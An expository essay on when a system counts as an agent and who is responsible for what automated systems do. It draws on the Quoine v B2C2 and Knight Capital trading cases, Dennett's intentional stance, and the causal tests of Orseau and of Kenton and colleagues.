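# When a system counts as an agent, and who is responsible for what automated systems do

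## Agents, policies, causal models and kinds of responsibility

An agent is a system that produces its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. A shopkeeper who cuts a price to clear old stock is an agent, unlike a hailstorm that ruins the stock. Philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists have proposed tests for telling agents from mere mechanisms. Moral philosophers and lawyers have worked out, mostly separately, when somebody is responsible for what a system does. The two questions now come up together because much software acts without a person approving each step.

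On 19 April 2017 a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading firm, sold the cryptocurrency Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate on an exchange operated by the Singapore company Quoine. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), traced the sales to an error six days earlier, when Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own quoting program. That program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped placing orders. Quoine made around 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange, so the list of open orders slowly emptied. From the few prices left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, and it bought Ether for them at the best price on offer, which came from B2C2's program. With too few orders to work from, B2C2's program had fallen back on a default price of 10 Bitcoin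 per Ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had included the default so that the program would never stall for lack of a price.

Thirteen trades moved about 3,092 Bitcoin from the two customers to B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible.

The judges decided who answered for the loss without having to ask in those terms whether B2C2's program was an agent or a mechanism that ran as its designer had built it. They noted that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output, and reasoned that the relevant knowledge was therefore the programmer's, from the time of writing until the trades. The programmer, Boonen, had not known of any mistake on the buyers' side, so the contracts stood.

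### Policies and causal models

A policy is the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does. In outline, B2C2's program computed a price from the twenty best orders on the exchange and used a default price when there were too few. The policy was also frozen, meaning that nothing the program's sales caused could change it. Boonen could change it, and had cut the default from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The court's description conflated being frozen with being deterministic. These are different properties, because a learning program can be deterministic and still revise its rule as results come in.

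Working out what a policy causes requires a model. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses structural causal models to define agents. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how its value depends on the others. Hidden background factors represent whatever the equations leave unexplained.

Take a seller much simpler than B2C2. Its program reads a market price of 100, and its policy is to quote 2 more than the market price. Each coin cost the seller 98. Every buyer has a private limit, which the seller cannot see: 100 for one buyer in five, 102 for two in five, and 104 for the remaining two. The equations are:

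- quote = market price + 2
- sale = 1 if the quote is no higher than the buyer's limit, otherwise 0
- profit = sale × (quote − 98)

At a quote of 102, four buyers in five buy. Each sale earns 4, so the average profit per buyer is 3.2.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. Suppose someone types in a quote of 104. This removes the first equation and leaves the other two in place. Two buyers in five now buy, each sale earns 6, and the average falls to 2.4. The market price remains 100, because the quote does not cause it. Intervening differs from observing because a clerk who finds a quote of 104 in the program's records can infer that the market price was 102 at the time, but would learn nothing about the market from a quote she had typed in herself.

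An intervention can also replace a rule. Suppose buyers change so that none will pay more than 100. The frozen policy still quotes 102 and sells nothing, while a quote of 100 would earn 2 on every sale. Kenton and colleagues propose an adaptation test based mainly on whether a system's policy would change in such a case.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case, given what actually happened in it. Suppose a buyer took the quote of 102, and we ask whether the same buyer would have paid 104. The purchase rules out a limit of 100, and the two remaining limits are equally common, so the chance is one half. For a new buyer, about whom the seller knows nothing, the chance is two in five. The calculation uses the evidence to narrow down the hidden factor, here the buyer's limit, then changes the quote and recomputes the sale. Blame usually depends on this kind of reasoning, since people want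 to know whether this loss would have happened if this person had acted otherwise.

### Boundary, source, goal and adaptation

None of this settles which systems in a model count as agents. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and cognitive science and found that most relied on terms, such as "action" and "goal", that themselves needed defining. They proposed three conditions: an agent is an individual distinct from its surroundings, it is an active source of its interactions with them, and it regulates that activity according to some norm. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates the account in four parts. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The fourth part is also in the 2009 paper's full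 definition.

Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate each condition with a case that fails it. A gas in a container has no boundary of its own, only the container's. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a boundary, and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother is the source of the activity. In a Parkinson's tremor, the body moves itself, but no norm governs the movement. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions.

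The second condition was the hardest for them to define. Energy does not identify the source of an action, because a gliding bird controls where it flies even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence also fail, because a person who falls off a cliff and a person who dives from it look alike for all but a split second. They propose instead that an agent can, at least at certain times, change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver does by jumping.

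The two papers differ on who draws the system's boundary and sets its norm. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the system must do both for itself. A robot counts as one thing with one purpose only because a designer or observer treats it that way. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane and dies if its chemistry fails. B2C2's program does not avoid it, because although the default price kept the program running, Boonen chose that price for B2C2's purposes.

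The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency requires metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that artificial systems therefore lack even minimal agency. The original account is less strict. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they leave room for other self-sustaining networks, such as habits or patterns of neural activity.

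Abel and colleagues take the opposite view on boundaries and norms. They argue that whoever judges a system has to choose where it ends, which causal variables to use, what counts as a real goal and what counts as adapting. These choices make up a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of 20 degrees", so some further principle has to exclude trivial goals. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. Their view is still the more workable one for judging software, since an inquiry into a trading program need not stop at the first condition. However, two careful judges may disagree because they chose different reference frames.

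### Mental states or functions

An older tradition explains agency in terms of the mind. In the 1950s and 1960s, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson tied agency to intentional action, which is action for a reason, and their work still shapes the philosophical debate. In a standard example, a person turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something the person did, but only because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

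Davidson added a causal theory, on which a desire and a belief together cause the action and must cause it in the right way. For example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and the thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. The desire caused the movement, but the climber did not act. Most philosophers who hold this theory also require beliefs and desires to be real internal states with the right content, and Davidson thought only creatures with language had beliefs and desires.

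On that view, only people acted intentionally in the B2C2 affair. The court reasoned similarly. The legal doctrine of mistake depends on what someone knew, so the judges traced the program's output back to a person.

Functional accounts define agency by what a system does, without reference to its inner life. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites the best-known set of criteria, from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders in 2004. They require that an agent and its environment act on each other, that the agent can change its state without a direct prompt, and that it can change the rules by which its state changes. B2C2's program exchanged orders with a market but could not rewrite its own rules, so it does not meet the third criterion.

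Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the definition of Kenton and colleagues. They define an agent as a system that generates actions towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adjusts when that relation changes. A thermostat reacts to temperature but fails the second and third conditions. Its designers used a model of how heating works, but the thermostat itself has none, and its thresholds are fixed. Miehling and colleagues require autonomy only over means, so a system can qualify even if someone else sets its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept this.

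Theories that define agency by belief and desire seem too demanding to cover bacteria, and perhaps much of what people do by habit, such as driving a familiar road. Functional theories risk counting any device with outputs as an agent, because any such device can seem to pursue some goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which the mental-state theory covers intentional agency and more basic kinds of agency exist alongside it. If that is right, a trading program could be a basic kind of agent without having the mental states that blame normally requires.

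### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" also has several senses, and something can be responsible in one sense but not in another, as the losses of the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that Knight's order router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

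Causal responsibility belongs to whatever caused the harm, whether a person or a thing. Here the causes included a botched installation of new code in late July and a function, defective since 2005, that Knight had left in the router.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what people knew and could have done. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so how much the recipients should have understood is debatable.

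Whoever must pay or bear a penalty under the rules is legally responsible. The SEC charged Knight over inadequate controls, among other things, and the firm agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

A contract can also make someone legally responsible without fault. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an article from the consumer-finance site Finder, compares the published terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents to the public. All five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers, for example, assume all risk for trades that an agent executes, and Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents they connect. A customer who did nothing blameworthy may therefore bear the loss, though a consumer article does not establish how a court would treat these terms.

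Lawyers also distinguish between persons and agents. A legal person, as Fourie explains, is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties, while a legal agent can create them through its own actions. Young children are legal persons, since they can inherit property, but they generally cannot bind themselves by contract. Moral agency, by contrast, concerns the intentions and motives behind an act. A corporation is a legal person and a legal agent, but philosophers still dispute whether it is a moral agent.

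Fourie classifies agency along three dimensions: whether it is legal or moral, whether the agent is an individual or a collective, and whether the agent is human. This gives eight combinations, which Fourie grades by how widely scholars accept them.

| Kind of agency | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, individual | Competent adult (conventional) | Animals, possibly AI systems (controversial) |
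| Legal, collective | Joint authors liable for libel (contested) | Corporations, states (conventional) |
| Moral, individual | Adult (conventional) | AI systems (controversial) |
| Moral, collective | Nations, peoples (contested) | Corporations, states (contested) |

The typology lets someone discuss legal agency for an AI system without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Fourie thinks legal agency may become worth considering where no human decision adequately accounts for what a system did, though it would not replace the responsibility of developers, owners or deployers. How to penalise such an agent remains unsolved. The typology classifies agency but does not test for it, so it cannot show that B2C2's program belongs anywhere in the table.

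### Agents without responsibility

Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent, but nobody blames it for an infection, so being an agent is not enough to make something responsible. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) apply the same point to software, arguing that calling a system an agent does not shift any moral responsibility from people to the system.

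Some critics would rather not use the word "agent" for AI systems, because they think it hides the people who build and run them. Chan and colleagues share this worry but favor keeping the word. They argue that people who rule out in advance that software can be an agent will not notice when they are handing control to it.

People can also be responsible for what an agent does. Chan and colleagues give the example of employers who are liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, though such an employer is actually liable for its own carelessness in choosing the employee. Many countries also have vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Either model could apply to a firm that deploys a trading program, but only under the first could the firm avoid liability by showing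 that it took care. Harder cases, in which nobody seems to meet the conditions of responsibility, are called responsibility gaps.

It helps to settle the facts about the system before deciding who pays. A judge who begins with the payment will be tempted to call the program an agent, or a mere tool, according to whom that verdict would spare. The work therefore runs in this order:

1. Test the behaviour. See whether a goal predicts what the system does better than a plain description of its mechanism.
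2. Test adaptation. Change what the system's actions cause, and see whether its policy changes in response.
3. Vary the boundary and the variables. B2C2's program alone had a frozen policy, while the program together with Boonen did not, so a verdict has to state which of the two it concerns.
4. Check the conditions of responsibility for every candidate, including the people and firms around the system. This step is due even when the system fails the first two tests.
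5. Allocate the blame, the penalty and the cost, which may fall on different parties.

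## Testing whether behaviour is best predicted by a goal

The behavioural test compares ways of predicting what a system will do. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three, which he called stances.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its material and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. An observer taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the system works as its designer intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn,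 and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three examples from Dennett's later work. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much easier to describe by its goal. This can be true even of a system that does no planning. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contains a network that can play well by picking a move straight from the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and gives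 an opponent a good deal of information.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance has to add predictive power. An observer could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But the observer already knew the lectern would do nothing, and made up the belief and desire to fit. The stance does add predictive power in chess, because a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering for a player who wants to win.

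Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, adds a condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, which is that a goal should unify behaviours that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. A physiologist would probably find no mechanism that all these behaviours share and its other behaviours lack, but they do share a goal. The condition helps to explain why the thermostat is such a weak case, since one mechanism covers everything it does.

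### The device-or-agent calculation

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs and past outputs to the next output. An agent chooses outputs that serve some goal in some environment, possibly with mistakes. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals and gives each a weight. Every entry assigns a probability to the outputs that the system actually produced. The weighted average of these probabilities is M_d for the devices and M_g for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

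P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A vague description scores badly because it assigns much of its probability to outputs that did not occur. A class of descriptions with many free settings also scores badly, because only a small share of the descriptions in it have the right settings.

The test case was a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices responded only to the triangle's last move and to what lay directly ahead: a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 contexts and, with four possible moves in each, about 280 trillion rule tables. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal, knew the map and took a best move except for some unknown rate of error.

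The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
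| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The straight run favoured an agent by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy one by almost 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues attribute the higher ratio to how hard the balloon in that run was to reach. A system can therefore pursue a goal badly and still count as an agent.

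Some of the other verdicts depend on what the lists include. The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only if agents may switch goals on the way. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description scored much better. The list of goals contained only balloons, so it left out avoiding walls, which an onlooker might say the wall-follower wanted to do. The calculation gave the random walk a 0.92 probability of being a device, although both descriptions scored worse than the 138.63 that would have come from guessing each move with a chance of one in four. P(agent) only compares the two classes, so it does not show whether either predicts well.

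The experimenters could also make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. The results therefore show that the calculation sorts paths much as people would expect, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on working systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about the small grid worlds and describes experiments in more complex environments.

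### Ten identical moves

To see where the numbers come from, suppose the triangle moves right ten times, always in the same context, with an empty cell ahead. Each move is the single best one for reaching the magenta balloon and is wrong for reaching the other three balloons.

On the agent side, every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Given the magenta goal, the probability that the first move is the best one is 1/2. Each success makes a low error rate more likely, so the probability rises to 2/3 for the second move, 3/4 for the third, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/11 for all ten moves. The magenta goal has a quarter of the weight, and the other goals add almost nothing to the total because each would need ten errors in a row.

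On the device side, every mixture of the four moves is equally likely at the start. The first move to the right has a probability of 1/4, the next 2/5, then 3/6, up to 10/13. The paper's formula gives the same product:

- M_g = 1/4 × 1/11 = 0.0227
- M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 0.0035
- P(agent) = 0.0227 / (0.0227 + 0.0035) = 0.87

This is a strong verdict about something that only moved right ten times, which the simple mechanical rule "always go right" also describes. The devices explained the behaviour less well because their class allowed any mixture of moves, so the observer had to learn from scratch which move the context called for. The observer had less to learn about the agents, which came with a map and only four possible goals.

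Suppose the observer instead considers four simpler devices, each of which always makes one particular move. They do exactly as well as the agents if they have the same unknown error rate, and much better if they make no errors. The last row of the table below uses the original devices again, but the ten moves occur in ten different contexts, and each is again the single best move for the same balloon.

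| Devices considered | Contexts | M_d | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture of moves in each context | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.87 |
| Always one move, with errors | 1 | 0.0227 | 0.50 |
| Always one move, without errors | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Any mixture of moves in each context | 10 | 0.000001 | above 0.999 |

The last row illustrates Bennett's condition with one goal that covers ten situations, while the device needs a separate entry in its rule table for each. An observer of a real system learns more by watching it in varied circumstances than by keeping a long record of it in the same circumstances, and should test how well the simplest plausible device predicts its behaviour before reporting a verdict.

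Orseau and colleagues looked for a class of devices that nobody would have to choose by hand. In theory, the observer could include every rule that a computer can follow and halve a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description. But one of those rules is a program that works out what a goal-seeker would do. Any agent can then be described as a device, with its weight reduced only by a fixed factor, however long the observer watches. Reducing a device's weight for computing time as well lessens this problem, but almost everything may then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest a penalty for agents to compensate, but somebody has to set it. They call the result a subjective probability, relative to what the observer knows and assumes.

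### Goals that fit any behaviour

A goal that rewards nothing makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with whatever a system does. Abel and colleagues use this known result to argue that behaviour alone does not determine what a system's goal is. However, this particular goal does not help predict behaviour. In the calculation, an agent with nothing to gain would choose evenly among the four moves, so ten identical moves would have a probability of less than one in a million.

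Goals invented to fit a system's behaviour are harder to exclude. Abel and colleagues mention a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock, a goal that predicts its behaviour perfectly. They list three ways to rule such goals out: prefer simple goals, prefer explanations that assume as little as possible beyond the data (the principle of maximum entropy), or ask, with Dennett, whether the goal is useful to the observer. Simplicity may not be enough, since Armstrong and Mindermann, whom they cite for it, argue that simplicity cannot recover the preferences of an irrational agent.

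McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved how general the problem is. They study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, leaving open whether it really is one. In their setup, an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment with a success signal and asks whether the system's policy maximises its chance of succeeding there at least once. The imagined environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and need not resemble the real one.

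Every system is optimal for some such environment. If a system is deterministic, there is even one for which its policy is the only optimal policy. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. A rock, a broken thermostat and B2C2's trading program are therefore all optimal for some environment. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in the companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle by asking if their behaviour is optimal for some task. They name the approach of Orseau and colleagues as one affected by this problem.

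The theorem shows that it is not enough to test whether some goal fits the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the behaviour is under a weighted list of goals, and any reasonable list would give a tiny weight to a goal constructed to fit that behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't invalidate their calculation, but it shows how much the result depends on the weights. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and that explaining a real system by its belief that it must do exactly what it does would rarely be useful. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.

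Their work also shows that an observer cannot infer a system's beliefs from its behaviour without also considering its goals. Suppose a system's first attempt at a task succeeds nine times in ten. Success leads to room X and failure to room Y, and the two rooms look the same. Pressing A in X brings a second success, but in Y only pressing B brings any success. A system that wants to succeed at least once should always press B, because A helps only if it has already succeeded. An observer who saw it press B every time might conclude that it believed it was in Y, even though the odds were nine to one that it was in X.

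### Accidents and single choices

Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and the goal "reduce the flow" then describes its behaviour well, although the rock is not there for that reason. But the device description "stays where it is" fits equally well, which weakens the example. If the calculation used error-free devices like those in the third row of the table above, it would classify the rock as a device.

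The objection is stronger when the accidental behaviour is complicated. Suppose one triangle steers itself to a balloon and a second replays a recording of its moves. Both would take the same path and get the same score. The same problem arises with the coin seller from the earlier example. Its frozen policy adds 2 to the market price, and the resulting quote of 102 happens to earn more on average than 100 or 104 would. "Add 2" and "maximise profit" predict the same quote, so records of similar days couldn't be used to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues address this with the adaptation test, which changes what the quotes cause.

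They also object that the calculation is uninformative for a system with only one simple choice. If a system can only go left or right, any description of its policy is already about as short as it can be, so a goal cannot shorten it. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues confirm this. With two moves, one context and two opposite goals, M_g and M_d are always equal, so P(agent) stays at 0.5 no matter how many moves the system makes or which ones. But a very simple system may respond to what its actions cause, so a result of 0.5 here should be treated as inconclusive.

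### Reading beliefs from internal states

An observer who can inspect a system's mechanism can ask whether its internal workings are consistent with rational pursuit of a goal, rather than comparing predictions of its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022) take this approach in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker must choose actions for reward without directly seeing the true state of the world.

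Their interpretation assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the problem. It requires that when an input moves the system to a new internal state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. It also requires that the system's output is always the best action for its current belief.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, following a solution that the engineer Edward Sondik published in 1978. A value of 0 represents certainty that the hidden state is 2, and the machine takes action 1. In the decision problem, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine receives a signal that has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and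 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's update rule also moves the number from 0 to 0.25.

Under this test, an agent must be consistent, but its beliefs may be false, since a system can reason perfectly from a wrong picture of its surroundings. The rewards exist only in the interpretation of its behaviour. An advantage of this test is that a system remains an agent when someone moves it to an environment where it fails.

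The method needs no list of rival devices, so it avoids the difficulty with the ten moves. But the observer must know the system's internal dynamics completely, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. They also require exact Bayesian updating, so people and most working software would fall outside the definition. Even complete knowledge of the mechanism narrows the choice of goals and beliefs without settling it. For an earlier version without goals, McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for consistent belief updating as relatively weak and note that such interpretations are never unique.

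### Agency and the eye of the beholder

If the verdict depends on the observer's lists, weights and knowledge, agency may seem subjective. The philosopher Robert Nozick put a version of this worry to Dennett. In his example, Martians can predict every human movement from physics, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, so it seems that people would not be believers from their point of view.

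Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Suppose they predict every finger movement and vocal cord vibration of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, they have missed the pattern. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett did allow that two interpretations of the same person may sometimes be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them.

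He still held that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives the intentional stance a more realist reading, on which its success is evidence that a system is an agent but does not make it one. Similarly, physicists accept gravity because it explains what they observe, but gravity is distinct from their explanations. The evidence is strongest when nobody can explain the system adequately without treating it as an agent.

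List argues that a correct description of a system at one level does not make a description at another level false. This is a reply to some critics who say that talk of goals is only a useful shorthand for what is really a mechanism. A computer passes electricity through microchips and also runs applications, and software engineers could not work without the second description. Similarly, a person's neurons and their reasons can both explain how they voted.

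On List's reading, the observers who put the probability of an agent at 0.87 and at 0.08 disagree about a fact, and better evidence could lead them to agree. This answers the charge that observers create agency by adopting a stance, but it does not tell them which devices to put on their lists. McGregor and colleagues have shown that a description in terms of goals is always available, so its availability is not evidence of agency. The observer has to show that the goal explains something that the best mechanical description leaves out.

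## Testing whether the system would adapt its policy

Suppose two programs sell coins to the buyers in the earlier example. One always quotes the market price plus 2. The other tries new quotes whenever its profit falls, then keeps the one that earns the most. On an ordinary day both quote 102, so you couldn't tell from their records which of them is pursuing profit.

If the buyers stop paying more than 100, only the experimenting program lowers its quote. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They start from Dennett's idea that an agent's outputs are moved by reasons. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

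### Outcomes and rules

Kenton and colleagues make the test exact by using two kinds of variable. Object-level variables are ordinary ones, such as a quote or a sale. Each has its own mechanism variable, which represents the rule for how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese in one of the outer squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slides the opposite way.

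| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice | Its policy |
| Its new position | The chance *p* that it ends up on the side it chose |
| Whether it gets the cheese | The chance *q* that the cheese is on the right |

Suppose *p* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.9. The mouse finds the cheese if it picks the correct side and keeps its footing, or if it picks the wrong side and slips:

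- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this starts going left. They also swap if *q* stays at 0.9 and *p* falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slides the wrong way. The mouse's policy therefore depends on two other rules, one for the ice and one for the cheese.

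Causal models usually exclude such links between rules. For example, the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in every country, even though the share of people who live at high altitude varies. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's policy is an exception because it does depend on other rules, and their test checks for that dependence.

### Changes the system can learn about

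An experimenter can interfere with the mouse in two ways. A mechanism intervention changes a rule and gives the mouse a chance to learn the change. The experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times, moves the cheese to the left in most trials, and observes the mouse's choices once they have settled. An object-level intervention changes one outcome in one trial, for example by pushing the mouse to the left after it has chosen to go right. The mouse cannot prepare for this, so its failure to respond does not show whether it is an agent.

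The informal definition leaves unstated the condition that the system must know about the change. Miehling and colleagues include it when they restate the definition, describing systems that would adapt if they "were aware" of the change. If a tester moves the cheese overnight and watches only the first trial the next morning, the result doesn't show whether the mouse would adapt, because the mouse may not yet know that the cheese has moved.

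The change also has to be large enough to make a different policy better. If *p* falls from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still has a 0.58 chance of finding the cheese, against 0.42 for going left. A competent mouse keeps going right, and so does a clockwork mouse that can only go right. The tester should therefore work out which policy would be best after the change before running the test.

### Means and ends

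The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To separate ends from means, the experimenter cuts the links between variables. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese on the toss of a coin, wherever the mouse is standing, and the mouse learns this. It no longer has reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no link to cut, and the mouse's policy still responds to the cheese.

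Kenton and colleagues call the link from the cheese rule to the policy a terminal edge. In general, a link from the rule for W to the rule for V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. The rule for V still responds to the rule for W when W no longer affects anything else.
2. The rule for V stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

The second condition excludes things that respond without a purpose. A spring becomes stiffer if the factory changes its steel, even if the spring lies unused in a drawer. The mouse, by contrast, would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved if its choice had no effect on where it went.

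The same method can identify the goal of the experimenting coin seller. Suppose each coin now costs the seller 101 instead of 98. Quoting 100 now loses 1 per buyer, while quoting 102 earns an average of 0.8 and quoting 104 earns 1.2. The change in cost affects only profit, so if the program responds by changing its quote to 104, profit is its goal. A model with more variables might show that profit was a means to something else.

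### The two algorithms

For each pair of variables, Algorithm 1 holds all other variables fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow. It then checks each arrow between rules against the two conditions above and marks the terminal edges.

Algorithm 2 uses this map to identify agents. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain that a variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its rule, and a goal if a terminal edge leaves its rule. Decisions and goals connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a goal and the position as neither. If no rule responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

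The full procedure can take a lot of computation. When asked how much, Kenton and colleagues roughly estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the algorithm may also have to try every combination of values for the remaining variables. With ten variables that take two values each, this means up to 256 combinations for each of 90 ordered pairs. In practice, a tester would choose a few changes that matter and try only those.

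### The rock, the thermostat and the trained policy

A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe does not grow when someone widens the pipe. It therefore fails the adaptation test, even if the goal "reduce the flow" describes what it does well.

A thermostat also fails this test. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooling device. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

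They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The policy usually stops changing when training ends. If someone then swaps the controls of a trained game-playing program, so that "left" moves it right, the program presses the same buttons as before and loses. Training it again with the swapped controls would produce a different policy, so the training process adapts even though the trained policy generally does not.

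Even a very capable system can fail the adaptation test. AlphaGo's move-picking network does well on the behavioural test but would fail the adaptation test once frozen. The two results are compatible, because the behavioural test shows that the network's moves suit a goal, and the adaptation test shows that this fit came from training.

Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Kenton and colleagues' announcement of the paper, Roman Leventov thought that most readers would find it strange to call "a system with its creation process" an agent, since people usually think of agents as physical objects. The phrase is awkward, but accident investigators routinely consider a system together with the process that created it. When a bridge fails, they examine the bridge as well as how engineers designed it and what they changed.

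### Finding what did the adapting

When a frozen system behaves as if it had a purpose, the test gives us reason to examine whoever or whatever shaped it. In the B2C2 case, Boonen twice lowered the program's default price, so investigators should ask which effects prompted each change. Testing the program alone would not reveal them.

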